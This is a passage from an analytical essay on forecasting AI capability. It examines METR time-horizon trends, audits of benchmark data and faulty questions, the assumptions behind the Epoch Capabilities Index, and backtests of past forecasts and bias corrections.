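However, progress can speed up at one company without speeding up at the frontier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points out that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with competitors. It also reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

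Even a real acceleration may not last. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. The reason is that developers can't keep raising the share of their compute that goes to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Once that share is sizable, compute for reinforcement learning can't grow faster than total compute for long. A forecaster who accepts this argument would expect the fast trend to slow, whatever curve fits the results so far.

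### Observations that would separate the curves

Curves that later diverge can look similar over the period with data. Suppose seven models came out half a year apart, and a straight line fitted to the logarithms of their horizons rises by 2.8 doublings a year, equivalent to Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months. A second curve adds 0.3(x² − 1) doublings to this line and a third subtracts the same amount, where x is the number of years from the middle of the record. Over the three years of data, neither curve differs from the line by more than a factor of 1.3, well within the uncertainty of a single model's horizon.

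| Curve | At the latest model | Six months later | A year later | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bends up | 16 h | 59 h | 249 h | After 10 months |
| Straight | 12 h | 32 h | 84 h | After 16 months |
| Bends down | 9 h | 17 h | 28 h | Never |

The last curve peaks at 74 hours after about three years. Even if the horizons followed the upward-bending curve exactly, a straight line would explain 99% of the variation in their logarithms. So the 98% that Kwa and colleagues reported is weak evidence against a bend of this size.

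If the models scatter around the curve by half a doubling, the standard error of the bend is 0.22, so a true bend of 0.3 is only 1.4 standard errors from zero. Even if endless repeated runs reduced the scatter by a tenth, the bend would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero. Six more models in the gaps between the seven would raise this to 1.7, but two more models over the following year would raise it to 2.6.

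Those two models are useful only if METR can measure their horizons. After a year, the straight curve has reached 84 hours and the one that bends up has reached 249. Both are far beyond the 30-hour limit of the suite behind these analyses, so METR could tell either one from the curve that bends down, but could not tell the two apart.

Longer tasks would also help show whether a bend in the horizon trend comes from the models or from the tasks. A sudden rise in the horizon could mean that ability is growing faster, or that 60-hour tasks are hardly harder for AI than 20-hour ones. To find out, METR would have to give the new tasks to older models as well as the latest ones. If difficulty levels off, the gap in success rates between 20-hour and 60-hour tasks should be small for every model that can do some of each. If ability has accelerated, the newest models should also do markedly better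 than older ones on the 20-hour tasks.

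## What audits of the benchmark record show

Every reanalysis of METR's results starts from the same passes and failures, so two analyses that agree don't independently confirm each other. The wider public record has a similar problem, because many of its thousands of scores come from the same few tests or depend on the same faulty questions. Costa set out to forecast AI capability from training compute, concluded that the public data could not support such a forecast, and audited the data instead.

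### Seven complete records out of 62

Costa gathered what was public by 12 August 2026 about 62 selected AI systems. Of these, 35 were open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained model, and 27 were closed. His counts imply the following split:

| Systems | Compute and METR horizon | Compute only | Horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 closed | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| 35 open-weight | 0 | 35 | 0 |

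A forecaster who wants to relate horizons to compute can use only the seven systems in the first column. None of the sample's closed systems from 2026 has a compute estimate, so a line fitted to these seven describes mostly older models. In a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an Epoch AI staff member says that compute figures in Epoch's data are also much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, and that Epoch tests small models less often. When Ho and colleagues compared individual benchmarks with METR's horizons, 20 of their 38 benchmarks had fewer than five models with both a score and a horizon.

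Excluding release dates and other administrative entries, Costa's record has 71 quantitative results, and 52 of them come from METR's time-horizon programme. The record has horizons for 26 systems, so the 52 are probably a 50% and an 80% horizon for each system, which METR reads off the same fitted curve. Costa measures the concentration by dividing one by the sum of the sources' squared shares. The result is 1.85, which means the results are slightly more concentrated than if two sources had each supplied half of them.

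This figure measures concentration, not statistical information. If n results share a source and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as an average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results. So 52 results are equivalent to about nine independent ones if ρ is 0.1 and about two if ρ is 0.5. Costa did not estimate ρ. The concentration matters less for the slope of a trend, because shared errors largely cancel.

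The audit is a preprint by a single author, and its percentages apply only to his sample. He chose systems partly because they had the records his planned forecast needed, which probably made METR's share larger than in the public record as a whole. The sources look more varied in the much larger collection that Zhu (2026) assembled for *The Price of Intelligence*, which has 4,605 scores of 782 models on 64 benchmarks. Of those scores, 23% came from Epoch AI's own evaluations, 34% from independent leaderboards and 26% from the models' developers, and the rest had no stated source.

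Few benchmark results have a second measurement to check them against. Only 357 of the 3,796 pairs of model and benchmark, or 9%, had more than one published score. Developers, who have an interest in the result, supplied 40% of the scores on the ten benchmarks that connect older models with newer ones, compared with 19% on the others. The scores on those ten benchmarks matter most for a long trend.

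### Linking two versions of a test

When a benchmark changes, a forecaster has to link the old scores to the new ones. The usual way is to run some models on both versions and fit a line. For METR's horizons, it is:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β log₂(old horizon) + ε

Here ε is the scatter around the line. If β is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. If β is greater than 1, horizons grow faster on the new version.

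Costa fitted this line to seven systems that METR had measured on both its original task suite and the enlarged one of January 2026. He found a β of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out any one system gave values between 1.126 and 1.275. If the relation held over the whole record, a doubling time of 207 days on the old suite would become 172 days on the new one, with a range of 149 to 203. The slope does not show which suite is more accurate. But a forecaster who used the old suite for early models and the new one for later models, without linking them, would mistake some of the difference between the suites for a change in AI capability.

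Seven systems are too few to measure β well. Costa calculates that, with this much scatter, a study of seven has an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if the departure is at least about 25%. Detecting a departure of 10% would take about 31 systems. An undetected 10% departure would change a doubling time of 207 days to 188 and shift the forecast date of a threshold eight doublings away by five months.

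The number of systems needed also depends on how widely their old scores are spread. Doubling the spread halves the standard error of β, so about ten systems with twice the spread would give the same precision as 31 with the original spread. Costa's fit treats the old horizons as exact, although METR's intervals for them are wide.

For tests scored in percentages, the answer can also depend on the scale used for the scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages, the slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 1.31, so the new test seemed to spread the models out more. After he converted each score p to log(p/(1 − p)), which gives more weight to gains near 0% and 100%, the slope was 0.98 and the difference disappeared. Adding models would make both estimates more precise, but the forecaster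 would still have to choose a scale. MMLU-Pro also tests different skills, so the two tests aren't interchangeable whatever the slope.

### How the capabilities index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and estimates how hard each one is from models tested on several of them. It also estimates each benchmark's slope, the α in its S-curve.

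Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index. One has the slope of WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and the other has the slope of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. When a model's capability rises from 145 to 150, its expected score rises from 49% to 59% on the first benchmark and from 48% to 72% on the second. A model tested only on the first benchmark that scores 59% therefore has the same estimated capability as a model tested only on the second that scores 72%. But this comparison works only if other models have been tested on both benchmarks, because their results determine the slopes.

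The method makes three strong assumptions. The first is that a single number describes a model's capability on every kind of task. The second is that scores on every benchmark rise with capability along an S-curve of the same shape, although its position and steepness can differ. The third is that a benchmark's difficulty is the same for every model, old or new, which is false if developers have trained newer models on its questions.

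The method also needs scores that aren't close to 0% or 100%. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because a score near either extreme gives little information about how far the model's ability is above or below the benchmark's difficulty. New benchmarks often have few scores in that range. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make forecasts of when models will master them too late.

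Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have none because they fix the scale. The other models' intervals are relative to those two. They cover noise in the scores but not errors in the assumptions used to calculate them.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) shows how much a statistical model's structure can affect a forecast. It replaces the single capability number with four, for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities and older question-answering tests, and places groups of people on the same axes. In four of ten runs, the fitting procedure settled on a second solution with slightly different human levels. These small differences moved the dates at which AI models overtake people by a few months to several years.

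### One capability or several

In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) tested the assumption of a single number in two ways. The data came from the company Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered the 96 configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve selected benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic benchmarks, imitate paid work or the use of software tools. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and their acceptance thresholds before the analysis.

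The structural test used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables that could explain why scores rise and fall together. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. Only that factor met the standard rule for keeping one, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small, but its 95% interval excluded zero. The three-factor approach also predicted the other eight benchmarks better than the average did, so the extra information is not specific to economic tasks. However, with decision-tree methods, which were less accurate on this data, the average predicted better than the three factors.

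A single index therefore captures most of what separates these models, and another benchmark of the same kind would largely repeat it. This is weaker evidence for a single underlying capability than it looks, because release date alone explains about half of the first factor's variation. Two unrelated skills would also rise together across models released over several years if both improved every year. To remove this effect, Zhu subtracted the part of each score that release date predicts. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%, but with 96 configurations, the interval for the drop includes zero.

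A forecaster who uses the index to predict one kind of work assumes that the skills will keep improving together. The balance of skills already differs somewhat between developers. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on software problems than their overall capability predicted and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A forecast about software is therefore safer with an index built from software tests, such as the one in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*.

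### A scale without a natural unit

Even if one number were enough to measure capability, it would have no natural unit. Benchmark results show which of two models did better, but the distance between them on the index comes from the assumed S-curve. With the usual curve, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as the same gain as going from 73% to 88%. Another curve might fit the scores about as well and keep the models in the same order, but space them differently.

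A dated forecast depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. If the best model scores 0, 1 and 2 in three successive years, a straight line reaches a threshold of 4 two years after the last score. Squaring every number preserves the order of the models and the ability that the threshold represents. But the scores become 0, 1 and 4, the threshold becomes 16, and a line through the last two scores reaches it four years after the last score. More scores of the same kind cannot show which scale is right.

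METR's time horizon has a unit, the minute, but a minute of human time isn't a unit of AI capability either, since Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with task length. Ho and colleagues link their capability score C to the horizon with the formula

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Linear growth in capability therefore means exponential growth in the horizon, measured in minutes, and both descriptions of the pace are equally correct.

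Zhu's work on prices shows that the distances between models on a capability scale can change while their order stays almost the same. Zhu built the scale from benchmark scores to estimate how fast the price of AI falls for a given level of capability. Ten benchmarks link the older and newer models on the scale, and six of them behaved differently for the two groups, a sign that some developers may have trained on the questions. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.998). But it reduced the estimated yearly fall in the logarithm of the price by 0.40 under one treatment of measurement error and by 0.51 under another, which is large next to estimates that ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. Under a third treatment the reduction was only 0.17, and the interval included zero. Zhu's results are about prices rather than forecast dates, but a forecast that extends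 a capability trend uses the same distances.

### Faulty questions

Some errors in the benchmark record come from the questions. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist several hours or more. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a new version in June, after people checked the set. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

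If the recorded answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves the problem is marked wrong no matter how many times it is run. A commercial blog post, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), reports that the corrections in the benchmark's new version raised scores across the board and left the rankings mostly unchanged. A forecaster who kept the old scores for old models and used the new version for new ones would therefore count the increase from the corrections as progress.

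OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software issues on which Kwa and colleagues had measured a doubling time of 70 days. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 issues that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each issue, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 issues (59.4%). In 49 issues, the automatic tests required details of one particular solution and so rejected other working solutions.

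Averaging over the 64 runs could not remove these faults, but the engineers used repeated failures to choose which problems to review. They did not review the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably, where most tests lenient enough to accept wrong solutions would be. The audit therefore does not measure the share of faulty problems in the whole set.

Faults like these can distort the slope of a trend as well as its level. Suppose that all 82 problems are unsolvable and the other 418 are sound. A model that can solve half of the sound problems then scores 42%, and one that can solve 90% of them scores 75%. The faults lower the stronger model's score by more, so on the S-curve scale of the capabilities index, progress between the two models looks about a third slower than it is. No model could score above 84% without cheating, so any forecast of when models will legitimately reach 90% would be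 wrong.

Leaked questions raise scores, which partly offsets the effect of unfair tests. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which can let a model reproduce the expected solution even when the test is unfair. Nobody has measured the size of this offset, and it varies from model to model.

Epoch AI had earlier judged the benchmark's error rate to be relatively low, but its *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". It also notes that Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 problems and substantially upgraded its agent software in February 2026. Scores from before and after that upgrade come from different tests with the same name, so a forecaster would have to link them like scores from any two versions of a benchmark.

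A newer benchmark is not necessarily sounder. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, a successor. AI agents investigated the problems, and five engineers reviewed each one that had been flagged. The engineers marked problems as broken more often than the agents did, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* (2026). AI reviewers can make an audit cheaper, but if an audit uses only AI reviewers, finding few faults is weak evidence that the benchmark is sound.

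### Additions that would carry new information

The easiest way to add data would be for developers to publish the training compute of the 19 closed systems in Costa's sample that lack a figure for it. The number of systems with both compute and a horizon would then rise from 7 to 26 without any new tests. If the spread of compute stayed the same, the standard error of the slope between the two would fall by about half. Testing the sample's 35 open-weight models would also help, and it wouldn't require the developers' cooperation because all 35 already have compute figures and need only a horizon. But most of them are probably weaker than the leading closed systems, so a forecaster would still have to assume that the same relation holds for those systems.

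Costa also recommends retesting a fixed panel of open-weight models whenever a benchmark changes. Testers can still run these models on a new version years later, even after companies have withdrawn their closed ones. The panel should include both weak and strong models, because a wide spread of scores makes the link between versions more precise. Correcting faulty questions also requires retesting, since old models need scores on the corrected set.

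A second measurement programme would reduce an error that further METR results cannot remove. In the earlier example, METR's choice of tasks gave its results a shared error of half a doubling, or 104 days at the long-run pace. Averaging METR's results with those of an equally uncertain programme would reduce this to 73 days, and the gap between the two would give a first estimate of how large such errors are. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has started work of this kind. Costa describes its May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which used held-out tasks, fixed agent software and fixed limits on how much text the model could generate. To be comparable, the two programmes would have to test some of the same models, but they would need separate tasks and human timings. If the second programme reused METR's, its results would share METR's errors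 and the error would stay close to 104 days.

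## How error grows with forecast distance

An audit can find faults in the data, but only a backtest can show how far off a forecast would have been. In published backtests on released models, errors usually grow as the target moves further from the data. But many of these backtests also use less data for their longer forecasts, so they can't show how much of the growth comes from distance alone.

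### Ten times more compute

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) tested forecasts based on training compute. It covered 11 model architectures in 36 sizes, with compute spanning five orders of magnitude, and used two large benchmarks, BIG-Bench and MMLU. Owen used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss, then calculated the least compute that could have achieved that loss. He fitted an S-curve to the scores of the models with less compute and used it to predict the scores of the models with more.

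For models with up to ten times more compute, the forecasts of aggregate scores were off by 6 percentage points on average. If compute quadruples each year, as in the earlier examples, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. The more steeply scores rise with compute, the less time a 6-point error represents. If the score rises by 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute, 6 points correspond to a factor of two in compute, or six months.

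The error grew gradually with distance. Forecasts also worked poorly when all the models in the fit had low scores.

Scores on single tasks were harder to predict than aggregate scores. The error was below 10% for over half the tasks but much larger for some, particularly multiple-choice ones. The forecasts for single tasks were still clearly better than chance or a simple average.

In 2022, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It tested whether the tasks with the largest gains from a small model to a 7-billion-parameter one also had the largest gains from that model to Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. The correlation was about zero, and comparisons with other models gave similar results.

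A correlation of zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because both improvements depend on the middle model's score. If that score is too high by chance, the first improvement looks too large and the second too small. Let g be the variance in how fast tasks truly improve, assuming that each task keeps its own pace, and let v be the variance of the noise in each score. The expected correlation is then:

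(g − v)/(g + 2v)

This is zero when g equals v, even though some tasks do improve faster than others. The post considers this explanation but calls it unlikely that the two effects would cancel every time. But they don't have to cancel exactly, because the correlation is within 0.07 of zero whenever g is between 0.8 and 1.2 times v.

One reply to the post pointed out that 62 tasks tested on the same pair of models are closer to one observation than to 62. Adding models helped in a way that splitting the benchmark into more tasks would not have. Epoch AI attributes the earlier finding of unpredictability to the small number of models examined.

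### Six methods tested on 38 models

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways to forecast the benchmark scores of frontier models. Each method starts from a model's release date or its training compute. It then either predicts the score directly with an S-curve, or predicts a general measure of capability with a straight line and converts that into a score.

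They tried two general measures. PC-1, the first principal component, is the single number that captures the most variation in scores across benchmarks. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They tested each method on the second, third and fourth groups, each time fitting it to all the earlier groups. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks.

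| Starting point | Direct | Through PC-1 | Through Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 10.5 | 19.7 |

Forecasts that used a general measure of capability as an intermediate step were more accurate when based on release date than on compute, perhaps because release date also reflects improvements in training methods. This ranking is uncertain because each group contained few frontier models.

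In every test, the forecasts covered only the next group of models, and some test periods lasted just two months. The 8.2-point error is therefore weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be, as Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge.

### The forecasts for January 2026

The same paper, published in February 2025, contains forecasts for January 2026, about 11 months later. They start from release date and use Elo as an intermediate variable. This method was second-best in the backtest, but was chosen because Elo ratings were available for almost all frontier models.

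Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for simple agents and for the best publicly known agents, which used software that developers had optimized for the benchmark. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified with their simple agent and 62% with the best public one. A fair check therefore has to compare each forecast with results from agents optimized to a similar degree.

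Epoch AI's review of a forecasting survey gives the best agents' scores at the end of 2025. For simple agents on SWE-bench Verified, the closest match is in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026), which reports a run by the benchmark's maintainers using the same small agent for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, and it belongs in a comparison for January because Anthropic had released it in November 2025.

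| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agents | 87% | 80.9% | +6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple agents | 54% | 76.8% | −23 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), best agents | 66% | 82% | −16 points |
| RE-Bench, lightly optimized agents | 0.73 | 1.13 | −0.40 |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts. The result is only roughly comparable with the forecast, because it covers only five of the seven tasks and the agent may have been better optimized than the forecast assumed.

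The forecast for simple agents had the largest error. According to the benchmark's website, the maintainers' agent had only a command line, while the agent that Pimpale and colleagues used also had a Python shell and a file editor. Extra tools therefore don't explain the maintainers' higher score, but extra computation might. The best models in the 2026 run used a high reasoning setting, whereas Pimpale and colleagues limited each attempt to 50 messages and two million tokens. Scores improved significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its own agent software, test environments and token limits in February 2026.

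The two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified differed by 33 points, but the results differed by only 4. The gap measured on early models poorly predicted the gap on later ones. The gap also differs between models released close together. On a related benchmark, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that OpenAI's own agent software raised scores by about 4 points for GPT-5.4 and 25 for GPT-5, compared with a simple command-line agent.

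Reasoning models are the most likely cause of the low forecasts. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary of the same study, notes that almost all the models in the fit predated reasoning models, and that some of the researchers already thought their estimates were too conservative. More results from the older models would not have shown how much reasoning would improve performance.

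The paper also forecast when agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted around March 2026 for the best agents, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, and January 2028 for simple agents. An unsigned leaderboard from April 2026 lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%, so the forecast for the best agents was about right. The forecast for simple agents was at least 16 months too late, since Vals AI's leaderboard had Claude Opus 5 at 97% with a simple agent by 1 September 2026. Some of the rise in scores may not reflect ability, because OpenAI found unfair tests and leaked solutions in the benchmark.

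RE-Bench scores passed 1 about a year earlier than the forecast date of December 2026. That was still within the 95% interval, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033 and so excluded very little.

The three forecasts expressed as percentages had a root-mean-square error of 17 percentage points, compared with 9.5 points for the same method in the backtest. The greater forecast distance may explain part of the difference, but the benchmarks had also changed from question answering to agentic tasks.

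Errors in percentage points are also hard to compare across score levels. On an S-curve, if a capability error makes a 50% forecast 23 points too low, the same error makes a 95% forecast only 3 points too low. A backtest can therefore show smaller errors as a benchmark approaches its ceiling, even if the capability forecasts have not improved.

A different method might not have avoided the misses. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecasts from 421 forecasters were 88% for SWE-bench Verified and 62% for Cybench, and both erred in the same directions as the fitted curves. For RE-Bench, however, the median forecast was 1.1, almost exactly right.

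### Predicting new models from older ones

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation (2026)* measured what happens to a prediction as the data behind it gets older. The researchers tested whether they could still compare models on questions that the best models all answer correctly. They gave an AI judge pairs of correct solutions from different models and asked it which showed more ability. They used reference models of known capability to convert these judgements into a capability estimate for each new model, then checked the estimate against that model's results on harder questions.

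The capability measure, θ, comes from the same kind of S-curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but this curve is fitted to individual questions and allows for lucky guesses. The error is the squared difference between the predicted and measured θ, so it is in squared units of θ rather than months or percentage points.

In one experiment on science questions, the researchers kept the same eight models from early 2026 as targets and used older and older reference models. The last two columns below convert the errors back to the capability scale and then to time. Average capability in the sample rose by about 1.2 units a year from 2023 to early 2026.

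| Reference models from | Squared error | Typical error in θ | Equivalent in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5 months |
| Early 2025 | 0.47 | 0.7 | 7 months |
| 2023 | 10.39 | 3.2 | 2.7 years |

The conversion to time is rough because the sample deliberately includes weaker models as well as strong ones, but it shows how bad the last result is. Assuming the new models were no better than the average 2023 model would have given a squared error of about 10.5, so the judgements barely improved on that assumption.

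Recent data mattered more than a sophisticated method. When the judge used references from early 2025, its predictions were worse than predicting the average capability of the late-2025 models for every new model.

The age of the references may not have caused the errors. The 2026 models were also far more capable than the 2023 ones, and the judges came from the same period as the references, so older references came with weaker judges. To examine this, the researchers kept the references fixed at late 2024 or early 2025 and predicted both older and newer models. The squared error was 0.14 for models one half-year period away and 0.59 for models two periods away. At the same distance, predictions were about as inaccurate for older models as for newer ones.

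The growing error therefore seems to depend on how much the targets differ from the references. The newer models' greater capability is not enough to explain it. However, with only eight targets in each period, the test could have missed a moderate difference between the two directions. It also doesn't fully separate the effect of age from that of dissimilarity, because models released further apart tend to differ more.

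In a test on mathematics questions, researchers used models from late 2024 to predict how eight models from early 2025 would perform. The squared error was 0.24 for the three non-reasoning models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. Both groups were the same distance away in time, so the extra error came from the change in the kind of model.

### Fewer models or a longer distance

Moving a backtest's cut-off date back leaves fewer models to fit and also puts the target further away. Owen's backtests confound these two changes when they hold out more of the largest models, and so does the Pythia backtest.

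A calculation shows how much this can matter. Imagine 16 models released at quarterly intervals, whose results scatter independently around a straight line with a standard deviation of s. A forecaster who fits the first 12 and predicts the last is forecasting four quarters ahead. Fitting only the first six means forecasting ten quarters ahead. The regression formula for extending a line gives the standard error of the fitted line for these two cases, and for the two combinations that such a backtest leaves out:

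| Models in the fit | 4 quarters ahead | 10 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.85s | 1.33s |
| 6 | 1.61s | 3.02s |

In the backtest, the error falls from 3.02s to 0.85s, a reduction of 72%. Attributing all of this reduction to the extra data would overstate how much adding old models improves an existing forecast. Doubling the number of models cuts the error by 47% at a forecast distance of four quarters and by 56% at ten.

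Even these figures include a benefit from a longer record, since the 12 models cover twice as much time as the six. If the six had been every second model from the same three years, their error at four quarters would be 1.15s, and adding the other six models would reduce it by only 27%.

Two of the studies come close to separating the effects. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem (2026)* tested 19 open-source models on 12 datasets whose material comes from different years, and used each model's score from one year to predict its score in a later year. The error rose steadily as the gap grew from one year to eight, and the largest errors grew the most. Every prediction used a single year's score, so having fewer data points cannot explain the rise. However, the models never changed, so the result concerns shifts in the test material rather than progress in AI.

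*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* kept the number of reference models at about eight while changing their age. In separate tests, the researchers kept the periods fixed and varied the number of questions. More questions helped in some cases and made little difference in others. In at least two cases, the error grew as the judge was given more questions and never came back down, probably because the judge repeated the same mistake. Removing the strongest reference models did far more harm than removing the weakest.

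But the judge in that study had already seen the new model's answers, while a dated forecast has to predict models that nobody has built yet. None of these studies varies the number of models and the forecast distance independently for that kind of forecast, so a forecaster cannot use their error curves to estimate how much another batch of old results would help.

Researchers could fill in the missing combinations with existing records. For each past cut-off date, they would fit the trend to different numbers of models and forecast several distances ahead. They could remove models evenly across the record to measure the effect of having fewer models, or remove the oldest models to measure the effect of a shorter record. AI's short history would still limit how many long-range forecasts they could test.

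### How many tests a backtest contains

Backtests often start a new forecast at every possible date, which produces many errors from few independent events. A seven-year record, about as long as METR's, allows a three-year forecast from the start of each of the first five years. Forecasts that start a year apart share two of their three years, so a surprise in those two years affects both.

If yearly shocks are independent and the trend wanders as in Farmer and Lafond's model, the average of the five errors is about as informative as the average of two independent errors. Treating them as five independent errors understates the standard error of the average by a factor of about 1.6. Starting a forecast every month would produce 49 errors, but their average would still be no more informative than the average of about two independent errors.

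Forecast errors on different benchmarks aren't independent, because the same new models produce all the scores. Pimpale and colleagues avoided overlapping test periods, but their six benchmarks all use the same three periods. A sudden improvement in models during one period would affect most of the benchmarks.

Choosing a method after seeing its test results also makes the evidence look stronger. If six methods all had a true error of 11 points, and chance moved each measured error by about 2 points, the best of the six would appear to have an error of about 8.5 points. This assumes the chance variation is independent, and the effect is smaller for methods tested on the same models because they share some of that variation. Still, selection probably made the best method in the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, which had an error of 8.2 points, look somewhat more accurate than it is.

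A forecaster can avoid this by using earlier periods to choose the method and testing it once on a later period. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* follows a similar rule for its judges. The researchers selected each judge by how well it predicted held-out reference models, without using the target models' results.

The same study does use hindsight in another way, because its estimates of each question's difficulty use the answers of all the models, including those from 2026. Pimpale and colleagues were stricter with PC-1, recalculating it for each test using only the scores of models released by then.

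The researchers published their forecasts for January 2026 before the results existed, so hindsight could not have influenced them. But the comparison with results covers only four forecasts. Three were too low, and the arrival of reasoning models probably contributed to all three errors.

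## Whether forecast bias stays stable over time

Three of the four forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues made for January 2026 were too low. If forecasts of AI capability keep missing in the same direction by a similar amount, a forecaster can measure the average miss and adjust the next forecast by that amount. If the miss changes from one period to the next, this adjustment can make the next forecast worse.

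### When to subtract past errors

Suppose that a method's forecast dates are b months too late on average, and that its errors vary around this average with a standard deviation of s from one forecast origin to another. The next forecast then has an expected squared error of b² + s². Subtracting the mean of k independent past errors removes the bias, but that mean has a variance of its own, s²/k. The expected squared error becomes s² + s²/k, so the correction helps only if

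b² > s²/k

With a bias of 6 months and a spread of 12 months, the correction reduces error when 36 > 144/k, where k is the number of past errors, so it breaks even at four. Without correction, the root-mean-square error is 13.4 months.

| Independent past errors | Error after correction (months) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 13.4 |
| 8 | 12.7 |
| 16 | 12.4 |

Even an endless supply of past errors would only bring the figure down to 12 months, because the spread between origins remains.

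AI forecasters rarely have four independent errors. For forecasts three years ahead, a seven-year record gives only about two, because the forecast periods overlap. With two errors and a spread of 12 months, subtracting the estimated bias helps only if the true bias exceeds 8.5 months. The forecaster has to estimate the bias from those same two errors, and their mean would typically be about 8.5 months from zero even if the method had no bias.

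Subtracting only part of the mean is safer. The best share to subtract is b²/(b² + s²/k). In the example with four past errors, this share is one half, and subtracting half the mean lowers the error from 13.4 to 12.7 months. But using this formula also requires values for b and s.

All of this assumes that the bias b stays the same. Suppose the forecaster knows the old bias exactly, but it has since changed. Subtracting the old bias then helps only if it has the same sign as the new bias and is less than twice its size. If forecasts used to be six months late and are now two months late, the correction makes them four months early.

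### The change of pace in 2024

Kwa and colleagues estimated a 207-day doubling time for models from 2019 to early 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports shorter doubling times for recent models. The table gives these doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Models in the fit | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged suite of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 197 |
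| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

On the original tasks, the interval for models since 2023 includes the long-run figure of 196 days, so those results alone give little reason to think the pace had changed by 2023. On the enlarged suite, the upper end of the interval is well below 197 days. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so follow a slightly different trend.

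The long-run figure hardly moved, partly because both columns use the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The figures for shorter periods fell by about a fifth. A short fitting window therefore makes a figure more sensitive to the choice of tasks, as well as to chance.

A chart by Poleg, based on METR's results file for 26 models up to April 2026, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023. The estimate since 2023 had barely changed after several more model releases and METR's correction of its code. The whole-record estimate had fallen, as happens when newer models keep exceeding a trend line that includes earlier, slower progress.

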